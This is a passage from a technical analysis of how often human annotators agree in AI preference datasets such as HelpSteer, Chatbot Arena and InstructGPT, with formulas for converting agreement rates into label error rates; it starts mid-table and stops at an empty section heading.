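| Ziegler and colleagues, continuations / summaries | Two authors | 4 | None (researchers) | 62% / 61% (±10) |
| Same | Annotator and author | 4 | Filtered on benchmark questions | 44% / 38% (±10) |
| Same | Two annotators | 4 | Filtered on benchmark questions | 38% / 46% (±4) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotator and researcher | 2, indifference excluded | Trained and kept for agreeing with researchers | 77% (±4) on one model's summaries; 73% (±6) overall |
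| Same | Two researchers | 2, indifference excluded | None (researchers) | 73% (±8) |
| Same | Two annotators | 2, indifference excluded | Trained and kept for agreeing with researchers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators | 2, taken from rankings | Screened, partly for agreeing with researchers | 72.6% (±1.5) |
| Same | Two annotators | 2, taken from rankings | Unscreened | 77.3% (±1.3) |
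| Anthropic, 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | 2, weakest preferences excluded | Chosen for their writing | About 63% (±5) |
| Dubois and colleagues | One annotator and the majority of three | 2, merged from 4, no ties | 16 of 34 kept for agreeing with authors | 66% |

Only two of the projects directly report how often two annotators agreed on a two-way choice. Among selected annotators, the rate was 72 percent for summaries and 72.6 percent for InstructGPT. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the summary task was narrow and InstructGPT's was very broad.

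AlpacaFarm's rate can be compared with the others after conversion to 62–66 percent, and most of the remaining gap may come from how the studies treat close pairs. If two annotators each independently answer "slightly better" 18 percent of the time, at least one of them does so on about a third of pairs. If they agree on only half of those, an overall rate of 64 percent implies 71 percent on the remaining pairs, very near OpenAI's figures. Real annotators may agree on more than half of the close pairs, in which case dropping those pairs would raise the rate less.

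Anthropic's 63 percent is best compared with the 73 percent agreement between annotators and researchers across OpenAI's summarization training set. Both figures measure how closely hired annotators follow a research team's standard, which OpenAI had trained its annotators to do. The four-way figures are comparable only with each other.

### How much of the 60 to 75 percent range survives

Coste and colleagues cite the 2019 project, the summarization project and AlpacaFarm for their range of 60 to 75 percent. None of those three papers reports a rate as low as 60 percent for choosing between two texts. The lower end appears to come from two researchers on the 2019 project, who agreed "about 60%" of the time when choosing among four texts. Hired annotators' rates on the four-way choice were 38 and 46 percent.

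Despite this mistake, the range is still roughly right, because other evidence supports almost the same numbers. AlpacaFarm's converted rate and Anthropic's 63 percent support the lower end, though Anthropic's figure doesn't measure agreement between annotators. InstructGPT's unscreened group supports the upper end, with agreement slightly above 75 percent. Agreement on two-way judgements in these projects mostly falls between 62 and 77 percent.

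The range is much less useful for judging a new dataset. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 samples and notes that this exceeds 60 to 75 percent. But the summarization researchers' agreement rose from 65 percent on hard pairs to 80 percent on easy ones, so a higher rate on different pairs is weak evidence about the annotators. A better starting figure comes from the study that most resembles the new dataset. That figure is about 72 percent for trained annotators and no ties, and closer to 62–66 percent for a forced choice between two responses from the same model.

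## Agreement in later preference collections

People choosing between two AI responses still agree about as often as they did in the early studies. Agreement was about 71 percent in the two main expert collections from 2025 and 2026, compared with 72 percent among OpenAI's trained summary annotators and 72.6 percent among InstructGPT's screened ones. Several later figures are much higher or lower, but most come from pairs with an obvious winner or from data that researchers had already filtered for agreement. No later project repeated an earlier one with the same pairs and rules, so agreement could have risen or fallen by a few points without anyone noticing.

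### Experts comparing long reports and professional work

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives the most precise recent figure, for reports that AI agents write after a long web search. Three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. That equals 2 × 0.714 − 1, the value kappa takes when chance agreement is 50 percent. Frequent use of a third answer such as "equal" would have lowered chance agreement and raised kappa, so the experts almost certainly had only two choices. The published interval on kappa corresponds to ±0.8 percentage points on the agreement rate.

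Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. These correspond to about 75 and 67 percent agreement if both responses won equally often. One pool of experts covered all topics, so the gap probably comes more from the subject than from the annotators, though different members may have handled different topics. This 8-point gap within one dataset is larger than most of the differences between datasets.

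For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare work by AI models with work by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. This scoring doesn't distort the figure much. If the experts had been forced to choose and had guessed whenever they saw a tie, agreement would have dropped by half the share of pairs that both called ties. Even if that share was 6 percent, agreement would still have been about 68 percent.

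The lack of a correction for chance matters more. Weighted kappa is designed for ordered answers, and the half-point rule used by Patwardhan and colleagues gives the same credit as linear weights on a three-point scale. They nonetheless argue that kappa suits their scores less well because win, tie and loss are ordered. The correction would be large for weak models, since two experts who share only a general preference for human work would still agree on most comparisons. The comparisons also weren't fully blind. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, for example, so experts could have agreed because they shared an opinion of AI work.

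Agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so the rate for the strongest models was presumably below 70.8 percent. The best model at the time was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work experts rated as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Because the task and the rules stayed the same, this pattern is better evidence than any comparison between datasets that close pairs lower agreement. It also suggests that agreement on tasks like these would rise again once models clearly outperformed the professionals.

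*ReFigBench* fits the same pattern, although its agreement rates compare an automated judge with people. The judge matched people's choices 75.3 percent of the time when the two results came from different model configurations, and 65.1 percent when only the workflow differed. People declined to name a winner in 30 percent of their 4,270 judgements, and both rates exclude those cases.

Agreement may have been much lower for research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare plans written by a model before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals and had 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 percent of judgements (±5.3), which is a win rate, not an agreement rate.

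The unanimous verdicts allow a rough estimate of agreement. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original model's on 2. If every expert had a preference, the other 67 goals split two to one, and two experts agreed only about 55 percent of the time (±6). Three people who each favoured the trained model 70 percent of the time, whatever the goal, would be unanimous on about 37 goals. So the experts agreed on which model was better overall but showed no sign of agreeing on which goals it had handled better. The true agreement rate could be higher, because the experts scored each plan from 1 to 10 and equal scores would make unanimous verdicts rarer. Goel and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.297, but it measures agreement between a jury of AI models and the experts' consensus.

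### Persuasion and advertising

The lowest directly reported rate is for persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared two arguments agreed on which was more persuasive 56.0 percent of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118. Everyone included had passed two attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

*ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents judge where AI research is heading, seems to contradict this. Three annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 to train a model of persuasiveness, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.821. But any two of them gave the same score only 59.0 percent of the time, though their scores were within one point 98.5 percent of the time. When answers range from poor to excellent, annotators can have a high weighted kappa on separate ratings and still disagree about which of two similar answers is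 better.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest differences of any of these collections. The two responses in each pair contained the same answer and advertisement, and differed only in where the advertisement appeared. Annotators could call a tie, which the researchers kept as a third answer. To check reliability, they split the data into random halves and used each half to estimate how popular each of four positions was. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisement carried a label and 0.966 when it did not.

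That is a separate quantity from an agreement rate, and the two can differ widely. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer an advertisement at the end of an answer to one at the beginning, whatever the answer is about. Any large sample of readers will show about the same 60 percent, but two readers chosen at random will agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

### General chat: the HelpSteer datasets and MultiPref

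*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.890 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which has 40,476 preference pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. It reports 0.878 for the previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. *Diverging Preferences* gives a much lower weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Part of the gap could arise because the lower figure uses preferences inferred from separate ratings, but most of it probably comes from filtering.

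For HelpSteer3, three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale with no tie option, or said that neither was valid. The researchers dropped any pair for which an annotator chose "neither". They then kept the three ratings that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart. They calculated kappa only after this filtering.

A filter like that produces a high kappa almost by itself. If three annotators answered every question at random, the two-point rule would remove 72 percent of the pairs, and weighted kappa on the remaining 28 percent would be about 0.8. It would be 0.76 if the step between "slightly better" for one response and "slightly better" for the other counts as one point, and 0.83 if it counts as two. With four or five annotators, the researchers can also pick the three whose answers are closest.

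When NVIDIA screened the original HelpSteer2 for high disagreement, about 10,000 of 12,000 pairs passed, far more than would have passed if annotators had answered at random. That pass rate is better evidence of the annotators' reliability than the high kappa of the remaining pairs, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the removal of outliers and disputed pairs.

In HelpSteer3, weighted kappa is lower for the multilingual part (0.857) than for general questions (0.896), but there is little sign that the multilingual annotators were less consistent. Weighted kappa measures differences between annotators relative to those expected by chance, which are larger when people use extreme answers more often. The multilingual annotators, supplied by a separate company, chose milder answers. The standard deviation of their final preferences was 1.70, compared with 2.04 for general questions.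 If the annotators for general questions had differed from each other by as much as they did but used that narrower range, their kappa would have been about 0.85.

The same calculation weakens the evidence that agreement rose slightly from HelpSteer2-Preference to HelpSteer3. Preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.72. After adjusting for that, its annotators' ratings were slightly closer to each other than those of HelpSteer3's annotators on general questions.

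The unfiltered figures in *Diverging Preferences* are more informative. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and could call a tie, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268. For HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores served as the preference. The kappa was 0.389, calculated on all the annotations, including pairs that NVIDIA left out of its public release. Since the scales differ, the higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean that HelpSteer2's annotators picked the same response more often.

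HelpSteer2 also does better on another measure in the same paper. Excluding pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators preferred opposite responses on 24 percent of its pairs, compared with 39 percent of MultiPref's. But this share tends to rise with the number of annotators. If each annotator picks the majority preference 90 percent of the time, a group of three will split on 27 percent of pairs and a group of four on 34 percent. Serious conflicts were also more common in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 15 percent of its pairs, compared with 11 percent of MultiPref's, so neither dataset is plainly more reliable.

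### Chatbot Arena and MT-bench

Each Chatbot Arena battle has only one voter, but *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a check in which graduate students, serving as experts, relabelled 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. They used search engines to verify the answers and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Two experts agreed 89.8 percent of the time when the opponent was Llama-2-13B and 79.4 percent when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model. An expert and the original voter agreed between 72.8 and 83.1 percent of the time.

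These rates are high largely because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. The two experts preferred it to Llama-2-13B 89.4 and 86.9 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, two people choosing independently at those rates would agree on 79 percent of battles. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure is 76 percent, only 3 or 4 points below the experts' actual rate. In the battles against Llama-2-13B, the original voters agreed with one expert slightly less often than this calculation predicts. Agreement could be much lower in battles between evenly matched models, which decide close rankings.

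*Chatbot Arena* attributes the gap between voters and experts mainly to voters overlooking factual errors. This is plausible for the battles with Llama-2-13B, but in those with GPT-3.5-Turbo, voters agreed with one expert more often (83.1 percent) than the two experts agreed with each other. With a sample this small, each rate has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so the data are too imprecise to show whether the explanation is right.

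On the first turn of MT-bench, human judges agreed 63 percent of the time with ties included and 81 percent without them. Zheng and colleagues found similar agreement on the follow-up question, at 67 percent with ties and 82 percent without. The 82 percent is above the early range, but the comparison favors MT-bench. Its six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4, so many pairs had one clearly better answer, and excluding ties removed a third of the votes.

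Arena's votes also offer indirect evidence about change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* follows 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed. Voters became harder to please, with the share of "both are bad" votes rising from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. If people had become worse at telling the responses apart, the stronger model's share of these votes should have moved towards one half.

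This is consistent with stable agreement on decided pairs but doesn't prove it, because the overall share can stay the same while voters disagree more about individual prompts. The growing number of "both are bad" votes also affects comparisons of agreement rates across years. These votes mostly replaced votes for a winner, so a rate calculated only on decided votes covers a smaller share of battles later in the period.

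### Checking an answer against a standard

People agree much more often when they have a fixed standard. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer was right, partly right or wrong. Three people judged each of 1,994 answers, and the average kappa between two annotators was 0.801, against 0.428 for the experts who compared research reports. On a balanced two-way choice, a kappa of 0.801 would require annotators to agree on 90 percent of pairs.

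The reference answer is only one reason for the difference. Han and colleagues required annotators to reach 80 percent accuracy on a pilot before joining the main project, and held weekly evaluation sessions during it. They also generated some of the answers without giving the model any source material, which probably produced many obvious errors.

*UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, reports a very similar result. Two annotators sorted 270 answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with human rights. They agreed on 81.9 percent of the answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.801. They had written the benchmark's questions, so they probably shared an understanding of them that outside annotators would lack. They also made sure that at least a third of the sample was misaligned, which keeps chance agreement low and so tends to raise kappa. Annotators for *ForeSci* had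 an almost identical weighted kappa but gave the same score only 59.0 percent of the time.

### Datasets without a human agreement rate

Some widely used preference datasets can't be used to measure human agreement. GPT-4 chose the labels in UltraFeedback and Nectar, as Wang and colleagues note, so repeated labels would show only how consistent GPT-4 is. Arena's public log has nearly 1.8 million battles with one vote each. The 2024 relabelling is therefore the best available evidence on how reliable those votes are, and it covers only two matchups.

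Publishing every annotator's vote is more useful than publishing a summary figure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used multiple votes from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 to train reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each response. Anyone with such votes can also calculate an agreement rate, treating ties however they need to, unless the publisher has removed the outlying votes.

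The table groups the figures by kind of judgement. Weighted kappas can't be converted into agreement rates. Intervals are at the 95 percent level.

| Source | Who was compared | Answers and ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert work** | | | |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two experts | 2 options | 71.4% (±0.8) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Two experts | Half a point if only one calls a tie | 70.8% |
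| Goel and colleagues | Two experts | Inferred from 1–10 scores | About 55% (±6), estimated from unanimous verdicts |
| **Persuasiveness** | | | |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two participants | Choice between two arguments | 56.0% |
| *ForeSci* | Two annotators | 7-point rating of one answer | 59.0% same score; weighted kappa 0.821 |
| **General chat** | | | |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Annotators, after removal of outliers and disputed pairs | 6 options, no ties | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
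| *Diverging Preferences*, HelpSteer2 | Annotators, unfiltered | Difference between two 1–5 ratings | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Diverging Preferences*, MultiPref | Annotators, unfiltered | 5 options, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Two experts | Treatment of ties not stated | 89.8% and 79.4%, by opponent |
| *Chatbot Arena* | Original voter and expert | Treatment of ties not stated | 72.8% to 83.1% |
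| Zheng and colleagues, first / second turn | Two judges, mostly graduate students | Ties included | 63% / 67% |
| Zheng and colleagues, first / second turn | Two judges, mostly graduate students | Ties excluded | 81% / 82% |
| **Checking against a standard** | | | |
| Han and colleagues | Two annotators | 3 levels of correctness | Kappa 0.801 |
| *UDHRBench* | The two question writers | 3 levels of alignment | 81.9% (±4.6); weighted kappa 0.801 |

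## Converting an agreement rate into a label error rate

The experts who compared long research reports disagreed on 28.6 percent of pairs, but that does not mean 28.6 percent of their labels were wrong. When two annotators disagree, only one of them has gone against the majority preference, and it could be either, while both may have gone against it when they agree. Converting an agreement rate into a label error rate therefore gives a result that depends on which pairs the errors fall on.

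Coste and colleagues noted that human annotators often disagree around 25 percent of the time and, to simulate this, mislabeled 25 percent of their dataset, without converting the disagreement rate into an error rate. But two annotators who each mislabel a random quarter of the pairs disagree 37.5 percent of the time and agree 62.5 percent (0.75² + 0.25²). That agreement rate is near the bottom of the 60 to 75 percent range they cite for human annotators, while 25 percent disagreement, or 75 percent agreement, is at the top.

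### If every label is equally likely to be wrong

Suppose each label goes against the majority preference with the same probability e, whatever the pair and whoever the annotator, and that errors are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are wrong, which has probability e². With only two responses to choose from, two wrong labels always match. So

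$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

and solving for e gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

At 75 percent agreement, e is 14.6 percent, well below the 25 percent that the disagreement rate suggests. (The equation has a second solution, 85.4 percent, but most labels can't go against the majority.)

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, a method for training on noisy preferences, call this pattern random symmetric noise and describe it as the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. They also write that many studies have observed preference noise of 20 to 40 percent, but this range is hard to use without knowing what each study counted. If it refers to disagreement between two annotators, the equal-error formula gives 11 to 28 percent wrong labels. If it refers to wrong labels, two annotators would agree on only 52 to 68 percent of pairs, which is lower than most published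 rates for people choosing between two responses.

The share of random labels is also easy to confuse with the share of wrong labels, because half of random labels are right by chance. Dubois and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels from their simulated annotators by replacing half of all labels with coin tosses. Replacing only a quarter of them would have flipped 12.5 percent.

### If the disagreement comes from evenly split pairs

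Now suppose that annotators are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two annotators always agree on the unanimous pairs and disagree on half of the split ones. If the split pairs make up a share s of the dataset, the agreement rate is a = 1 − s/2.

A pair that splits exactly down the middle has no majority preference, but one that splits 51 to 49 does, and nearly half its labels go against it. The label error rate is therefore also about s/2, which gives

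$$e = 1 - a$$

In this coin-toss case, 25 percent disagreement does mean that 25 percent of labels are wrong, but all the errors fall on half of the pairs. Flipping a random 25 percent of labels would also put errors on pairs where real annotators are unanimous, so it doesn't reproduce 75 percent agreement in this case either.

| Agreement rate | Error rate if every label is equally likely to be wrong | Error rate if pairs are either unanimous or evenly split |
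|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27.6% | 40% |
| 63% | 24.5% | 37% |
| 65% | 22.6% | 35% |
| 72.6% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 25% |
| 77.3% | 13.1% | 22.7% |

The two columns differ most at 62.5 percent agreement, where one gives an error rate of 25 percent and the other gives 37.5 percent.

The difference also matters to anyone who cleans a dataset by keeping only the pairs two annotators agree on. At 72.6 percent agreement, 3.7 percent of the remaining labels are wrong if errors are equally likely everywhere, because two people rarely make the same mistake. In the coin-toss case, 19 percent are wrong, because half of the evenly split pairs pass the filter by chance. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman similarly argue that, for annotated text in general, high overall agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for extracting a highly reliable subset.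 They also develop a way to estimate the noise in the part annotators agree on.

### The general formula

Real pairs can split in any proportion. Let p be the share of the pool that prefers response A on a given pair, and let d = |2p − 1| be the majority's lead. A pair that splits 85 to 15 has a lead of 0.7, an evenly split pair has a lead of 0, and a unanimous one has a lead of 1. On a single pair, two annotators agree with probability

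$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{1 + d^2}{2}$$

and one label matches the majority preference with probability (1 + d)/2. Averaging over all pairs, with E for the average, gives

$$a = \frac{1 + E[d^2]}{2} \qquad\qquad 1 - e = \frac{1 + E[d]}{2}$$

The formula for agreement is well established. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) derives it as a disagreement rate, (1 − d²)/2. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version for an annotator and an expert with different preferences, which reduces to the same expression when both come from one pool and pay full attention. The quantity 1 − e is also the highest accuracy a reward model can reach when tested on single labels.

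Agreement depends on the average of d², but the error rate depends on the average of d, so one doesn't determine the other. It does limit it. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, which means that a can't exceed 1 − e. And since the average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, E[d] can't exceed √(2a − 1). Together these give

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2} \;\le\; e \;\le\; 1 - a$$

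The equal-error formula gives the lower limit on the label error rate, reached when every pair has the same lead. The coin-toss formula gives the upper limit, reached when every lead is either 0 or 1. Other mixtures of pairs fall in between. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4 percent of the time, which puts the limits at 17.3 and 28.6 percent.

Suppose p is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The lead is then also uniform on 0 to 1, so E[d] = 1/2 and E[d²] = 1/3. Agreement is 66.7 percent and the error rate is 25 percent, about a third of the way from the lower limit (21.1 percent) to the upper one (33.3 percent). The error rate is also closer to the lower limit under the Bradley–Terry model if half the pairs have a reward gap of 1 and half a gap of 3. Two annotators then agree on 76 percent of pairs, and 16 percent of labels are wrong, between limits of 14 and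 24 percent.

Both examples fall nearer the lower limit because few of their pairs are close to a tie. A dataset with many obvious winners and many near-duplicates would fall higher. AlpacaFarm kept near-identical pairs and allowed no ties, so its annotators probably had to choose at random more often than in most datasets.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas don't distinguish between reasons for disagreement. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each annotator a personal probability of preferring one response and defines p as the average over the population. If annotators have fixed opinions, every personal probability is 0 or 1. Disagreement can also come from carelessness, which Liu and colleagues model as sometimes tossing a coin instead of judging. If careful annotators agree 75 percent of the time and each label has a one in five chance of being a coin toss, agreement falls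 to 66 percent. A converted error rate therefore includes both carelessness and honest differences of opinion.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that single anonymous choices can't distinguish between these explanations, however many choices are collected. Suppose annotators split 50 to 50 on a pair of responses. They may all be unsure, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or they may all consider the responses equal and pick one at random because the form has no tie option. The labels look the same in each case, and the conversion gives a 50 percent error rate for all three.

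The conversion requires the two labels to come from different people drawn at random from one pool, not from the same person asked twice. In the example with two firm camps, every annotator repeats their own answer, so repeat consistency is 100 percent. Putting that figure into the formula would give an error rate of zero, even though two random annotators agree only half the time.

The conversion also requires annotators to judge independently. OpenAI's summarization researchers reached 95 percent agreement after discussion, which would convert to an error rate of 2.6 to 5 percent, but that rate doesn't apply to labels given without discussion. The conversion also leaves out errors that most of the pool shares, because it measures errors against the majority preference.

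Finally, the conversion requires both annotators to pick one of the two responses. If a study drops ties, the converted error rate applies only to the remaining pairs. On MT-bench, for example, the 81 percent agreement without ties converts to an error rate of 10.6 to 19 percent for votes that weren't ties. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who see a tie choose at random when forced to pick. If those people instead tend to pick, say, the longer response, the majority preference on close pairs partly reflects that habit.

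Sampling error in the agreement rate carries over to the error estimate. Near 75 percent agreement, a one-point change in the agreement rate moves the equal-error estimate by about 0.7 points. The estimate is much more sensitive close to 50 percent, where 55 percent agreement converts to 34 percent error and 50 percent agreement converts to 50 percent error. We can therefore learn little about the error rate from a small study with agreement in the fifties. If measured agreement is below 50 percent, the formula has no solution, and the cause must be chance or a violated assumption, such as two groups with opposing standards.

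### Testing the formulas with a majority of three

One result from the summarization project gives some idea of where real annotators lie between the two limits. On the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labels agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time, and the most common label among three annotators agreed 77 percent of the time.

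The two cases predict different results. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, 72 percent agreement implies an error rate of 16.8 percent. A vote among three is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has probability 3e² − 2e³, or 7.5 percent. The researcher's label still has an error rate of 16.8 percent, so the vote and the researcher should agree on

$$0.925 \times 0.832 + 0.075 \times 0.168 \approx 0.78$$

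or 78 percent of pairs. In the coin-toss case, a vote among three coin tosses is just another coin toss, so agreement should stay at 72 percent.

The observed 77 percent is much closer to the equal-error prediction. It is also possible to work out which mixtures would fit both figures. If researchers and annotators belong to one pool, the vote agrees with a researcher at the rate

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3E[d^2] - E[d^4]}{4}$$

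and agreement rates of 72 and 77 percent together imply an error rate between about 17.5 and 20 percent. The 72 percent alone would have allowed anything from 17 to 28. One mixture near the top of the narrower range has a fifth of pairs evenly split and the rest splitting 87 to 13. In that dataset, a vote among three would lower the error rate only from 20 to 14 percent, because it can't resolve the evenly split pairs.

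Treating annotators and researchers as one pool seems fair here. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers about as often (73 percent) as with each other (72 percent), which would be unlikely if the two groups followed different standards.

The sample is the weak point, because most comparisons had one label and the repeated ones probably came from the shared questions the team used to calibrate annotators, which may not resemble the rest. The paper also gives no margin of error for the 5-point gain. If the true figure for the vote were 75 percent, the error rate could be as high as 24 percent. So the result is good evidence against a pure coin-toss pattern on this task, but it doesn't establish the error rate to within a point or two. General chat may also have more trivial or hopeless pairs than this narrow task.

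Repeating this test on another dataset requires at least four labels per pair. With three, the share of pairs on which everyone agrees is always (3a − 1)/2, however the labels split across pairs, so the third label only makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise. In the summarization test, the researcher supplied the fourth label. MultiPref has four annotations for every pair, so the test could be run there after deciding how to treat ties.

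### Converting AlpacaFarm's 66 percent

The 66 percent that Dubois and colleagues measured against a majority of three corresponds to about 62 to 66 percent agreement between two annotators. Putting 66 percent straight into the equal-error formula would give 21.7 percent wrong labels, which is too low. With equal errors, the error rate has to satisfy

$$(1-e)(1-v) + e\,v = 0.66, \qquad v = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

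where v is the error rate of the vote. The solution is e = 26 percent. In the coin-toss case, where voting makes no difference, the error rate is 34 percent. AlpacaFarm's labels therefore have an error rate of about 26 to 34 percent, compared with 17 to 28 percent for the summarization data.

The paper also reports the rate of disagreement with the vote, which it calls "variance", as 0.35 in the main text and 0.34 in the appendix. This equals the label error rate only in the coin-toss case. Otherwise it is too high, because it also counts disagreements where the annotator is right and the vote is wrong.

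Dubois and colleagues added a known amount of noise to the labels of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, so their results can be used to check this arithmetic. Before they flipped any labels, a simulated annotator disagreed with the majority of three others 26 percent of the time. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the majority's lead on every pair. The formulas predict that disagreement with the vote should then rise to 43 percent if errors were equally likely on every pair, or 42 percent if the original disagreement came only from coin tosses. The measured figure was 43 percent. The conversion works, but when labels are this noisy, comparing an annotator with a vote can barely distinguish the two cases.

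### Converting Anthropic's 63 percent

The 63 percent from Bai and colleagues is harder to convert because it compares crowdworkers with researchers, who may have different error rates. Suppose both groups have the same majority preference on every pair, and that each group's errors are equally likely everywhere. If e_c is the crowdworkers' error rate and e_r the researchers',

$$(1 - 2e_c)(1 - 2e_r) = 2a - 1 = 0.26$$

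The crowdworkers are wrong on 37 percent of pairs if the researchers never err, and each group is wrong on 24.5 percent if both err equally often. The agreement rate alone doesn't favour either answer. However, the researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, so researchers probably do err, and 37 percent is best read as an upper limit.

The agreement rate gives no useful lower limit on the label error rate unless we assume that crowdworkers and researchers share a majority preference. Each group could be unanimous but prefer a different response from the other group on 37 percent of pairs, and both would then have a label error rate of zero by their own standard. This is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness for themselves.

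A reward model trained on many crowdworkers' labels can average out their individual mistakes, as a vote does. If crowdworkers and researchers shared a majority preference and erred independently on 24.5 percent of pairs, a model that had learned that preference perfectly would agree with the researchers 75.5 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model agreed with the researchers only slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model's imperfections could account for much of the shortfall. The rest could come from pairs on which annotators split evenly, where there is little to learn, or from crowdworkers and researchers wanting different things from a response.

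## Why annotators disagree: slips, close calls and different standards

An agreement rate shows how often annotators disagree, but not whether they made careless mistakes, found the responses too close in quality to rank, or judged by different standards. It also doesn't reveal errors that most annotators share.

Whether more labels help depends on why annotators disagree. Slips average out over many labels. In a close call, the two responses are about equally good, so choosing either one does little harm. When annotators have different tastes, more labels only give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each response.

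### Slips of attention

In one conversation from Anthropic's 2022 data, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The response labelled as better suggests board games again, while the other suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) found such cases by comparing the dataset's labels with the scores of eight reward models and having three new annotators judge 160 of the pairs. They then sorted the unreliable labels by cause. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, they attributed 64 percent of cases to mislabelling. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, they attributed 2 percent to it.

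The 64 percent figure comes from at most 40 pairs, and pairs where eight models contradict the label are bound to include many mistakes. The contrast still makes sense, because a slip on an obvious pair produces one wrong label that almost any other reader would reject. It doesn't cause three new readers to disagree with each other.

Researchers can measure slips more directly with catch items, which have an obvious right answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs contained the same response twice. In the second round, annotators gave these pairs the top score of 5 in 15 of 16 judgements. One miss in 16 is compatible with a slip rate from under 1 percent to about 30 percent. Catch items are also easier than ordinary ones, so people may slip more often when they compare two long answers.

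Screening for attention doesn't remove most disagreement, as the 56 percent agreement among the screened participants in *STATe-of-Thoughts* showed.

### Close calls

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems and could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer on 44 percent of comparisons (30 to 58) and opposite answers on only 10 percent. On the remaining 46 percent, one called a tie and the other had a preference.

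Without the tie option, people who saw no difference would have had to guess. Agreement would have been at most 67 percent (44 plus half of 46), which is typical for a preference dataset, and at least 70 percent of the disagreements would have come from guessing. So an agreement rate in the sixties doesn't show that a third of annotators hold the opposite view.

Two responses can also be close because both are bad. In the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data, Yeh and colleagues found many pairs in which both responses were harmful, for example because both gave usable advice on cheating in exams. Their annotators could answer "both are bad" and often did. The original crowdworkers had to pick one, and their choice on such a pair may reflect little more than the wording of the responses.

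### Different standards

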